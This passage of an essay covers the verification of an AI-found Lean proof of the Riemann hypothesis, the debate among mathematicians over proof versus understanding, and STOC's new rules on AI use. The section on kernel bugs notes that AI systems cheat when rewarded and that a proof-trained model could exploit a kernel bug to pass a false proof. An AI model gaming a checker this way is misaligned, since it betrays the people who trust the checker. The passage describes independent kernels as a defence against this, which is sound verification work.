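Buzzard next asked whether this proof proves the statement in Mathlib. The file might contain a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` that means something else, as in the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that begins by redefining powers. A comparator is built to catch this. It compares the submitted proof, called the solution, with a challenge file that states the theorems, puts `sorry` where each proof should be, and imports only Mathlib. For each theorem in the challenge, the comparator finds the theorem of the same name in the solution and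 checks whether its statement, and the definitions the statement depends on, match exactly. It then lists the axioms the proof uses and passes the proof to one or more kernels.

The challenge for Alpöge's code consists of Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems from the release. Two independently written tools, the standard comparator and a checker called con-leche, compared these statements with those in the code and found no differences. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that his copies of Mathlib's 8,322 compiled files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a tampered library.

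### When the kernel might be wrong

Everything so far relies on the kernel to reject bad proofs, but a kernel is a program and can have bugs. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published an account of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. Buzzard noted in his post that some people concluded that a Lean check did not mean very much. They added that AI systems are known to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

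To check a proof, a kernel has to unfold definitions, compute with them and decide whether two expressions are the same. If it gets one unusual case wrong, someone may be able to combine that case with valid steps to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, and any other statement then follows. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by the distance between the centre line and any zero of the zeta function in the strip shows that the distance is 0, which proves the Riemann hypothesis. Any human reader would notice this in a short proof, but nobody was reading 17 million lines. A system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts also gets the same reward for a false proof accepted because of a bug as for a real one.

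The best protection against a bug in Lean's kernel is to also run the proof through kernels that different people have written from scratch, in different programming languages. An invalid proof that passed because of a bug in Lean's kernel would pass the others only if each had a bug in the same place. These are the main results for Alpöge's original code, from Sutherland's log, Maier's summary and a report by Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

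| Checker | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | the standard one | accepted all 175,187 files, one at a time |
| nanoda | written in Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | separate kernel | accepted every file; five needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Tenet, tenet-jvm | written in C# and Java | accepted the proof |
| con-leche | comes with a proof of its own correctness | accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
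| con-ron | comes with a proof of its own correctness | accepted the export |

None of these checkers rejected the proof, but older versions of two of them, con-leche and con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of its constructions. A newer version of con-leche handled that construction.

Independent kernels would not catch a fault in the rules of Lean's logic, since they all follow the same rules. Hales offers some reassurance by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the type theory Lean is based on, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would then also give a contradiction in the extended set theory. This argument covers only the rules, and a program that implements them could still contain errors.

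The checkers con-leche and con-ron are meant to close that gap. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes that condition unavoidable, and mathematicians already assume it whenever they believe an ordinary proof.

### What was left on trust

Even a checker that has been proved correct depends on the compiler that translates its source code and the processor that runs it. Con-leche is built with Lean's own tools, so a serious enough fault in those could affect it. Nanoda doesn't share that weakness, but nobody has proved it correct. Using both leaves very little room for error, because a false proof would have to get past unrelated programs in the same way on different people's computers.

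Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model had found the proof. This lack of independence would be a concern in most fields, but both published their logs and commands, so a sceptic can repeat the work without any AI. According to Sutherland, the quickest independent check takes under four minutes on a large machine and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

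The slowest checks had not finished when the communities published their statement. The statement lists Lean's kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier wrote that the kernel was still checking the whole export on the morning of 22 November. The last stages of the comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also still running. The gap was small because Lean's kernel had already accepted the files one at a time and several other checkers had accepted the whole export.

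A few days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a shorter, rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's group ran the comparator on it in its strictest mode, which uses six kernels. After five hours it reported "Your solution is okay!" Sutherland's runs gave the same result.

### The generalized hypothesis

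The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis and does not mention the generalized one, although the code contains proofs of both and the same kernels accepted both. The difference is that experts had reviewed Mathlib's version of the classical hypothesis long before anyone had a proof, while the formal statements about L-functions arrived with the proof, from the same source. A comparator can show that the code proves exactly these statements, but it cannot show that they mean what they are supposed to mean.

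The theorem statements, at least, are short. The challenge file that contains them imports only Mathlib, so a reader who trusts that library has about twenty lines to examine. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, states the main theorem in words: for every Dirichlet L-function, every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these lines by taking out one condition at a time and looking at what goes wrong. The word "strictly" turns out to be essential. Give every odd number the weight 1 and every even number the weight 0. The resulting L-function is

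L(s) = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s),

and it is zero whenever 2⁻ˢ = 1. That happens at s = 0 and at regular steps of about 9.06 up and down the imaginary axis. All these points have real part 0, so a version of the hypothesis that included the edge of the strip would be false. This kind of mistake could not have survived, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if the kernel is sound. A statement that covered too little would be more worrying, for example one that left out some of the L-functions.

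Rubinstein, a number theorist, looked for that kind of problem too. On his verification page, he reproduces all five theorems exactly as they stand in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. Naru News noted that the Lean groups had certified only the classical hypothesis as of 26 November. The generalized statement has therefore had fewer readers, but the remaining doubt is small because those readers were competent and the statement is much easier to vet than the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

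### A human draft on the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford interrupted a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to post another proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo says it reflects 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

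Brian Conrad, whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been reading the draft closely for months and had given extensive comments. Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more people before announcing anything. Alpöge's release made this pointless, so Vakil put out the draft as it stood and asked readers to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

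About eight hours later he added an update. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found in the argument with the help of different AI models.

Conrad may still have read the draft well, since Nick Katz also missed the flaw in Wiles's proof at first. The draft may also be repairable, as Wiles's proof was. But a model can go through 940 pages in an afternoon, while a person reading 10 pages a day needs three months. Several people can also try it with several models on the same day.

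The two kinds of AI check are not equally strong. When a language model reports a problem in a prose proof, somebody still has to decide whether the problem is real, and if it reports none, the proof may still be wrong. Masullo's readers used AI to do what referees do, but faster. Alpöge's proof was never in a form that could be read this way, and it did not need to be. If Masullo's argument can be repaired, though, people will be able to read it.

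### What people had learned by December

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as telling The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Several groups were already trying to find out.

A volunteer project called rh-trim first analysed how the parts of the proof's code depend on one another. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Mathlib did not contain. Volunteers then tried deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. This removed at most 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

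Sernau's version succeeded because it rewrote the proof instead of trimming it. It removed more than 99 percent of the code, and an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in an hour or two, compared with 21 hours on a powerful rented server for the original. A second edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000 lines with plenty of documentation. Scaling down from 250,000 pages for the original, Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because code written to be as short as possible probably needs more explanation per line. But Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink enormously, and it did so within a week.

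A picture of the argument was also emerging. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 parts and shows where the difficulty lies. The argument turns on a sum over primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 for every other n. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over all n up to y. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the number log 2π, or 1.838. For y = 10 the numbers that count are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and G(10) comes to about 1.861. That is 0.023 away from 1.838, and the hypothesis allows 0.146.

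A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^β. If β were greater than ½, the wave would eventually exceed an upper bound that grows only slightly faster than √y. Because the wave goes up as well as down, it is enough to prove an upper bound on G(y), without a lower one. The proof establishes an upper bound of this kind for positive combinations of such sums, over long ranges of y that start arbitrarily far out.

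*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) sums up the method as bounding one determinant from above and below. The upper bound comes from the chains of theta lifts. The largest terms in the two bounds agree, so they cancel, leaving the one-sided estimate for the primes. A theorem of Edmund Landau's then excludes zeros to the right of the centre line, and the mirror symmetry excludes those to the left.

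Number theorists know the step from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis well, and the volunteers behind the atlas used Lean to check it separately, taking the ceiling as an assumption. The ceiling itself is the hard part, because it draws on Galois representations, automorphic forms and other large theories, and few people know all of them. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, which he wrote with three AI systems, shows how much was still missing on 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates, and proves only the estimates. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further assumptions in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

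Yet nine days after the announcement, Axiom extended the method to prove new theorems about the zeta functions of totally real number fields. Such a field is made by taking the fractions and adding a root of a polynomial whose roots are all real, such as x³ − 4x + 1. Each field has its own zeta function, built from its own version of the primes. For simple cases, like the field made by adding √2, this function is a product of Dirichlet L-functions, so Alpöge's theorem already covered it. The zeta function of the cubic example is not such a product, so its zeros needed a new argument. Axiom's paper uses three published results without reproving them, and Lean has checked the deduction of the main theorems from those results.

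This weakens the idea that nobody can build on a proof before people understand it. Axiom had adapted the central idea to new objects, which is normally good evidence of understanding. But humans and AI both wrote parts of the paper, and it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human. Hexagon, the site that published the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts."

Mathematicians were keen to catch up. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk about the proof in Cambridge that drew almost more people than the lecture theatre could hold. Tao had expected mathematicians to need some time to absorb the proof, and the experts who could explain the outline by early December still had to work through most of the arithmetic.

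## Whether the point of mathematics is proof or understanding

The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, but few people can explain why it is true. Mathematicians disagree about how much that matters. They argued about it all autumn in blog posts, open letters and panel discussions, and many quoted a 1990s essay by William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist.

### Thurston and the field he emptied

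Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He chose this question over how they prove theorems, which assumes that progress consists of theorems. He doubted that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had much to do with whether the theorem was true, and thought that people also wanted to understand the proof. He compared this to someone new to computers who prints the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list wasn't what they wanted.

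Thurston's example of understanding was the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. He listed seven ways to think of it, including as the slope of a tangent, the speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and a set of rules for rearranging symbols. He remembered learning each one as something new. The differences between them tend to disappear in a formal definition, so a student can know the definition and still lack most of what a working mathematician knows about derivatives.

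Thurston had seen in his own career that good theorems can damage a subject. As a graduate student he studied foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay out because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Yet he believed there were still many interesting questions that people could probably have answered.

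He blamed the exodus on two things. His papers were written in a difficult style for readers who shared his background, and few did, so newcomers found the field hard to enter. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and, in a profession that rewards theorems, needed some left to prove.

Thurston took a different approach in his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of them. Then he put most of his effort into explaining the background. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish some of the proofs he knew, which left others room to find their own, and the field thrived. He concluded that people had mainly wanted "to learn my ways of thinking" and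 had needed his proof much less.

OpenAI's October release looks a lot like the foliations episode on a larger scale, with hundreds of strong theorems in papers that few people could read. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, as saying afterwards that "they have annihilated my field of research". Bad exposition, one of the two causes Thurston named, is now easier to fix because AI can help rewrite hard-to-read proofs. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, specialists moved towards the new results, not away from them. But doctoral students still have fewer theorems left to prove, even if the AI's proofs are readable.

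People who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his results on three-dimensional spaces as a great insight with too little published proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), they praised his account of communication but thought he had steered the discussion away from "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record". One of Thurston's own examples supports their concern. Experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right about the ideas, but Nick Katz's questions while checking the proof had exposed a flaw, which Wiles had not yet repaired when Thurston wrote this in 1993.

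### A pledge not to use AI

Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present. Thirty-two years later, the formal proof of a result often comes first, and some mathematicians want nothing to do with the AI systems that write these proofs.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding on 12 September, with the aim of protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". According to its *Members* page, everyone who joins promises not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. They also promise not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including papers, referee reports and lecture notes. Members may still use AI in their research if they write the paper themselves. They can also join an AI-free caucus by promising not to use AI models to find proofs, explore examples or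 pose research questions. In early October the association had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, about two-thirds of them (654) in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

Some of the association's reasons concern the environment, the economy and the power of companies, and would apply even if AI were an excellent teacher. But the association also argues that mathematical progress needs human expertise, which people acquire by writing and thinking carefully. If a model does that work, nobody becomes more expert, even if it proves a new theorem.

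The mathematician Peter Scholze told a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he will not use AI and is prepared to "die on that hill", according to Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. In a radio interview, summarised in Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026), Scholze said that mathematical training teaches people to think about a hard question for a long time, and that AI endangers this. He does not object to computers as such. In 2020 he asked for a Lean check of his own theorem, and in that project Lean checked reasoning done by people.

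His complaint about the elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31 is similar, since the equations showed that such curves exist but not where they came from.

The weakness of refusing AI is that it doesn't keep a problem open. A member of the caucus may spend five years on a question and learn a great deal, only for a model to answer it in an afternoon. This is one reason others have called for collective action. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

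Timothy Gowers agreed that there was a crisis but did not sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who try to understand in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also had his own reasons to resent AI. His group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove them without any such insight.

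Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in September that the standard of understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, he said, and it may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. Six weeks later, Axiom reported that the classification had rested on a faulty argument for four decades, which makes the precedent less reassuring. When understanding is divided among many people, an error can go unnoticed in a part that no one is examining.

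### Whether the goalposts moved

Buzzard wrote on 1 October that he wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. He expects AI to carry mathematicians faster to the limits of what they know, where human ingenuity can begin a more advanced adventure, according to *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»* (Alonso, 2026). This also explains his anger at OpenAI for withholding its results in September. In Alonso's summary, Buzzard called that a form of censorship because it left people working on problems that were already solved.

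Buzzard sorts his colleagues' reactions into the stages of grief and puts the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. That seems wrong, because its members call AI a fundamental threat to mathematical understanding and so can hardly doubt that it is powerful. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, also uses these stages and thinks his community is past denial. He worries more about bargaining, the hope that work can stay much the same after a few adjustments. He tells senior researchers to "snap out of it" and offers junior ones his sympathy.

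Outsiders have accused mathematicians of giving their biggest prizes to whoever proved the hardest theorems, then changing their story once AI proved hard theorems and saying the prizes had always been for understanding. Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said the prizes were for proving the hardest theorems. But he replies that experts have known for decades that prize-winning work brings new understanding along with a new theorem.

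Several texts from before the September proofs support him. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". In June, Harris (2026) called human understanding the primary goal in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which he co-wrote, lists understanding, clarity and judgement as products of mathematics alongside results. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, a panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) discussed what mathematicians value about their work. But all these people were already discussing AI, so a sceptic could say that they had seen what was coming.

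Thurston's 1994 essay is much better evidence, because no one was then defending the profession against a theorem-proving machine. But it also supports part of the charge, since Thurston wrote it partly to complain that his colleagues valued credit for theorems too highly. Mathematicians had said long ago that understanding was the goal, but they still judged one another by the theorems they proved. This did little harm while only people could prove hard theorems, because hardly anyone could do it without having new ideas.

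Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts the charge that mathematicians are moving the goalposts and sees nothing wrong in it. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance is whatever people assign to them, and that assigning it is part of a mathematician's job. He writes that if somebody invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. He is right that new proofs should be valued less when models can write them easily. But the comparison doesn't justify claiming now that theorems never counted for much.

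### Riemann's lecture and the proofs that followed

In *The Future of Mathematics*, published on 5 October, Jeremy Avigad (2026) advises mathematicians to attempt harder problems, with AI's help. His reasoning starts from two features of current models: they have been trained on the whole mathematical literature, and they can keep trying variations indefinitely. He thinks this explains why AI's solutions to open problems have a similar character, since the models succeeded where they could piece together available techniques. Developers train the models by rewarding any sequence of steps that ends in success, which produces "superhuman cleverness" but may miss creativity.

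His other advice was to "think bigger thoughts", and his example was Bernhard Riemann. In 1853 Riemann offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify as a teacher at Göttingen. Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann was least prepared for, the foundations of geometry. In the 1854 lecture, Riemann introduced the general idea of a manifold and separated a space's distances from its overall shape. Decades later Albert Einstein built general relativity on this geometry. Avigad argues, crediting the point to Matthew Ballard, that training based on success or failure could not have evaluated Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were too diffuse and came too late.

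The evidence on whether AI could go beyond available techniques changed almost at once. OpenAI's zeta-function theorem came the next day, the 3-SAT algorithm later that month and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. One can still describe the Riemann proof as a combination of known tools, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed, but combining them was a new idea, and much of the work that wins mathematicians medals could be described the same way. Avigad had written that AI was "not there yet" with novel insights, a view that was hard to maintain by December. The 3-SAT algorithm is stronger evidence against it than the Riemann proof, because Claude found the algorithm without human intervention, while Levent Alpöge steered the work on the proof.

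These proofs don't weaken Avigad's argument about the lecture, because each of them answered a question that people had already asked. But the argument has a gap. Nobody rewarded Riemann for general relativity either; he died in 1866, two years before the lecture appeared in print. He acquired the judgement that led him to those ideas from quicker feedback, such as reading, teachers and problems that worked out. A model trained on problems with quick answers might acquire such judgement too. Avigad's argument does show that developers cannot reward this kind of judgement directly, and cannot easily test for it, because a test that waited for the consequences would take decades to mark.

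The lecture's reception is also a reason not to judge new mathematics by how it reads at first. Felix Klein recalled that much of the lecture had seemed obscure to young mathematicians of his day, but later mathematicians admired its clarity.

### Four things people mean by understanding

Gowers tells a story from his childhood that helps to separate several meanings of the word. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. He took the differences between neighbouring cubes, then the differences between those:

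```
1    8    27    64    125
   7    19    37    61
     12    18    24
        6     6
```

He noticed that if you list the nth powers of the whole numbers and take the differences between neighbours n times, every number in the last row is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For cubes, it is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

Anyone who knows some school algebra can follow a proof that taking differences of consecutive cubes three times always gives 6. The difference between (x + 1)³ and x³ is 3x² + 3x + 1. Taking differences again gives 6x + 6, and once more gives 6. A reader could confirm that every step is correct and still have no idea what happens with fifth powers.

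The pattern holds because each round lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old exponent. So x³ leads to 3x², then to 3 · 2x, then to 3 · 2 · 1, and the lower terms disappear along the way. Someone who understands this can explain the pattern for fifth powers and predict that 5x³ − x ends in 30. Teaching it also requires finding out which part a particular student doesn't understand.

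AI and Lean have largely taken over checking the steps of a proof. Lean's kernel checks them more reliably than people do, and Thurston thought people were usually not very good at checking formal correctness.

Explanations of why a theorem holds are patchier. Models helped people understand the proof about Landau-Siegel zeros, but the elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31 came with no explanation, and people had only an outline for the Riemann hypothesis by early December.

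AI can reuse a proof before people understand it, as OpenAI's agents did when they went on from the Euler equations to Navier-Stokes. If being able to reuse a proof is enough to show understanding, then the models understand some of this mathematics. Thurston would have required more than reuse, because he measured success by whether mathematicians' work enables "*people* to understand and think more clearly" (his italics).

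AI may turn out to be good at teaching because it can explain proofs in conversation. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while a talk takes an hour and a 15- or 20-page paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation, the listener can interrupt and spend the time on whatever is unclear. A reader can do the same with a chatbot, though its explanation may differ from the proof in ways the reader doesn't notice.

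An explanation can't replace the reader's own effort. Gowers says he understood difference sequences much better when he met them in class because he had discovered them himself and "spent happy hours playing around with them". Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so an existing answer need not stop anyone from learning. But Gowers was 11 and didn't know about Euler, whereas a professional working on a famous problem will hear within hours if AI solves it.

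Thurston also thought that mathematical knowledge is held by a community of people who talk to one another and share a way of thinking. Looking back on his work on three-dimensional spaces, he was glad to have avoided the two outcomes he considered worst, which were keeping his discoveries to himself and presenting an "unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners". OpenAI came close to the first in September, when it held back more than 100 results, and 17 million lines of Lean came close to the second.

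### The comparison with chess

Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier-Stokes affair a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and people went on playing chess. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematicians should take comfort from this. They agree that a game can be worth playing whoever wins, and give the example of Twister, which nobody plays to win. But they think defending mathematics this way unnecessarily concedes that it is a game.

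The first objection is that AI had not really solved the Navier-Stokes problem. It had given an answer and a formal proof that made the answer certain, but a solution also needs a proof whose ideas people can understand, pass on and use. Historically, certainty and understanding came together, because nobody could construct a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede wrote this four days after OpenAI's announcement. Since then, specialists have explained and simplified the proof, and others have found a short, elementary refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. By the philosophers' standard, such answers can become solutions within weeks, and AI can help. Their objection therefore supports a role for mathematicians only as long as AI's proofs stay hard to read.

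By the philosophers' own standard, answers of this kind can become solutions within weeks, and AI can help. Mathematicians can therefore rely on this objection only while AI's proofs remain hard to read.

Their second objection is stronger. They argue that mathematics would not be over even if every open problem had an intelligible proof, because solving problems is only part of it. Mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and educate people. Most of this has no counterpart in chess, where the rules fix what counts as winning and players can't replace that aim with a more interesting one.

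The word "solved" is also misleading when applied to chess or mathematics. Strictly, solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. Computers have done this for draughts but not for chess, and Deep Blue only had to play better than Garry Kasparov. Nothing could solve mathematics in the strict sense, because no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. This limit applies to people as well as machines, so it doesn't imply that any mathematical work must be left to people.

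Buckmaster's remark holds up well as a comparison of strength, because machines have overtaken people at the task by which the profession ranked its members. Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, also sees a parallel in motive. She thinks companies chose mathematics because people regard it, like chess before it, as the ultimate intellectual challenge.

Chess organisers can keep computers out of a tournament, and spectators still want to watch people play. But a theorem proved by AI becomes part of mathematics, and no person can then be the first to prove it. Deep Blue's victory caused other chess players no such loss. Mathematicians also gain more than chess players did, because they can use the theorem to prove others. Braverman notes that some of his colleagues see the field as a competitive sport. They could preserve the sport by setting up contests without AI,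 but those contests would not give anyone a reason to pay for research.

### How much would be left for people

Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, is withdrawing from mathematical research to work on AI at OpenAI, according to Spektrum's *KI könnte mir irgendwann den Boden unter den Füßen wegziehen*. He has been harshly criticised for the decision. The headline quotes his concern that AI could at some point pull the ground from under his feet.

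*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at "most or all aspects of mathematics". This assumption strengthens the case for that fear. If AI is superhuman at all aspects, it will be better than mathematicians at choosing problems, inventing definitions and explaining proofs. Mathematicians who shift their focus from proof to understanding would then only delay being surpassed, and their work would consist of learning what AI already knows.

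Litt disagrees, arguing that people can deepen their understanding even as they become less necessary for producing interesting mathematics. He worries that universities and journals will fail to adapt, and that human understanding will stall as a result, even though AI could have advanced it. He thinks this outcome is plausibly the default.

In ETH Zurich's *No AI will replace mathematicians, but I am concerned about education* (2026), Alessio Figalli, a Fields medallist at the university, flatly denied that AI would replace mathematicians. His denial dates from mid-September, before most of the results that would test it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also expect mathematicians to remain, but in a profession that cares less about who owns a result and more about judgement, vision and communication. They foresee mathematicians interpreting AI's output and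 repairing the existing literature, among other tasks. Some of these tasks are no safer from AI than proving theorems, since Axiom's agents have already repaired the proof of the unbalanced group theorem.

Braverman's reply is the hardest to overturn because it does not depend on any limit on AI's mathematical ability. He writes that a machine may propose better questions than any person, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He adds that a society in which machines do most of the thinking needs numerate people throughout government and industry, or it will have to defer to the machines blindly.

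This establishes that people will have a say, but not how many of them will be employed. Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000, and a much smaller group could judge what is worth proving. But he argues that the community's judgement is credible only if plenty of people are actively doing mathematics. The history of foliations supports him. Thurston's theorems remained true after mathematicians left the field, but Thurston thought that by 1994 few still understood the subject as well as people had at its height.

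## Publishing, hiring and training after AI

Mark Braverman thinks mathematics needs a large community of active researchers, but the institutions that select and train them mostly reward proving theorems. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for the Netherlands, attributes this to what Terence Tao calls "proof scarcity". Correct proofs of hard results were rare and took a lot of work, and journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes grew up around rewarding them. AI has ended the scarcity, so journals and departments can now learn much less about a mathematician from a list of theorems published under their name.

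### Five new rules at STOC

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading ones. For STOC 2027, the 99-member programme committee voted for five new rules, which it regards as experiments. In explaining the rules, the committee writes that people can now use AI to produce papers on important open problems they don't understand.

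The committee feared it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and it expected more mediocre ones. Researchers in the field usually hold back work that falls short of STOC's standard, but an outsider with an AI model may not know that standard. People also learn about new work at the conference, which is difficult if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

| Rule | The committee's main reasons |
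|---|---|
| Each author may appear on at most five submissions | Fewer papers leave time for a meaningful discussion of each |
| Submissions carry the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work, and the committee can find reviewers without conflicts of interest more easily |
| Submissions are public | Authors have a reason to finish their drafts, and reviewers can give papers to an AI without breaching confidentiality |
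| Each submission comes with a video in which an author explains it | The committee wants to know that the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how | AI can help with research, writing and checking, as long as people make the judgements |

According to STOC's call for papers, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and only the committee and the paper's reviewers will see it. The paper must present its main ideas clearly within the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject a badly written paper without a full review. OpenAI's first manuscript on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo found completely unreadable, would presumably not have met this standard.

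The video is the most unusual requirement and probably the easiest to get around, since only one author has to appear and that author could read a script written by an AI. A recording also can't show whether the speaker can answer questions. Lance Fortnow could probably have talked for 20 minutes about Johan Håstad's manuscript before his adviser's question exposed the gap in his understanding. Still, the rule makes careless submissions take more work, because someone who generates five papers in a weekend has to prepare at least 100 minutes of explanation.

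Naming the authors puts newcomers at a disadvantage. According to STOC's *General Information* for the previous edition, reviewing was double-blind, so reviewers and authors did not know one another's names. Referees at mathematics journals normally know who wrote a paper, and Greiffenhagen found that they are warier of newcomers. If AI makes reviewers more suspicious in general, people without a publication record will suffer most.

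Gasarch (2026), Fortnow's fellow blogger, asks in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* what anyone is supposed to do with the information the disclosure rule requires. As he understands it, STOC will not hold it against a paper if AI supplied all the answers, or even the questions as well. Authors are responsible for errors whether or not they used AI, and referees should look for errors in either case. When he asked Gemini, it gave him several reasons for disclosure, but he rejected them all.

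Referees check only part of most papers, so it would help them to know which steps came from a model. But this depends on researchers disclosing their use of AI honestly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once people use disclosures to judge a researcher, researchers will word them carefully, "maybe in a misleading way or worse."

### Twice as many papers

STOC's public list of submissions contained 1,665 papers in November. The 2025 and 2026 editions had each received about 800. The committee had considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast, but thought there might be many more without measures to limit growth.

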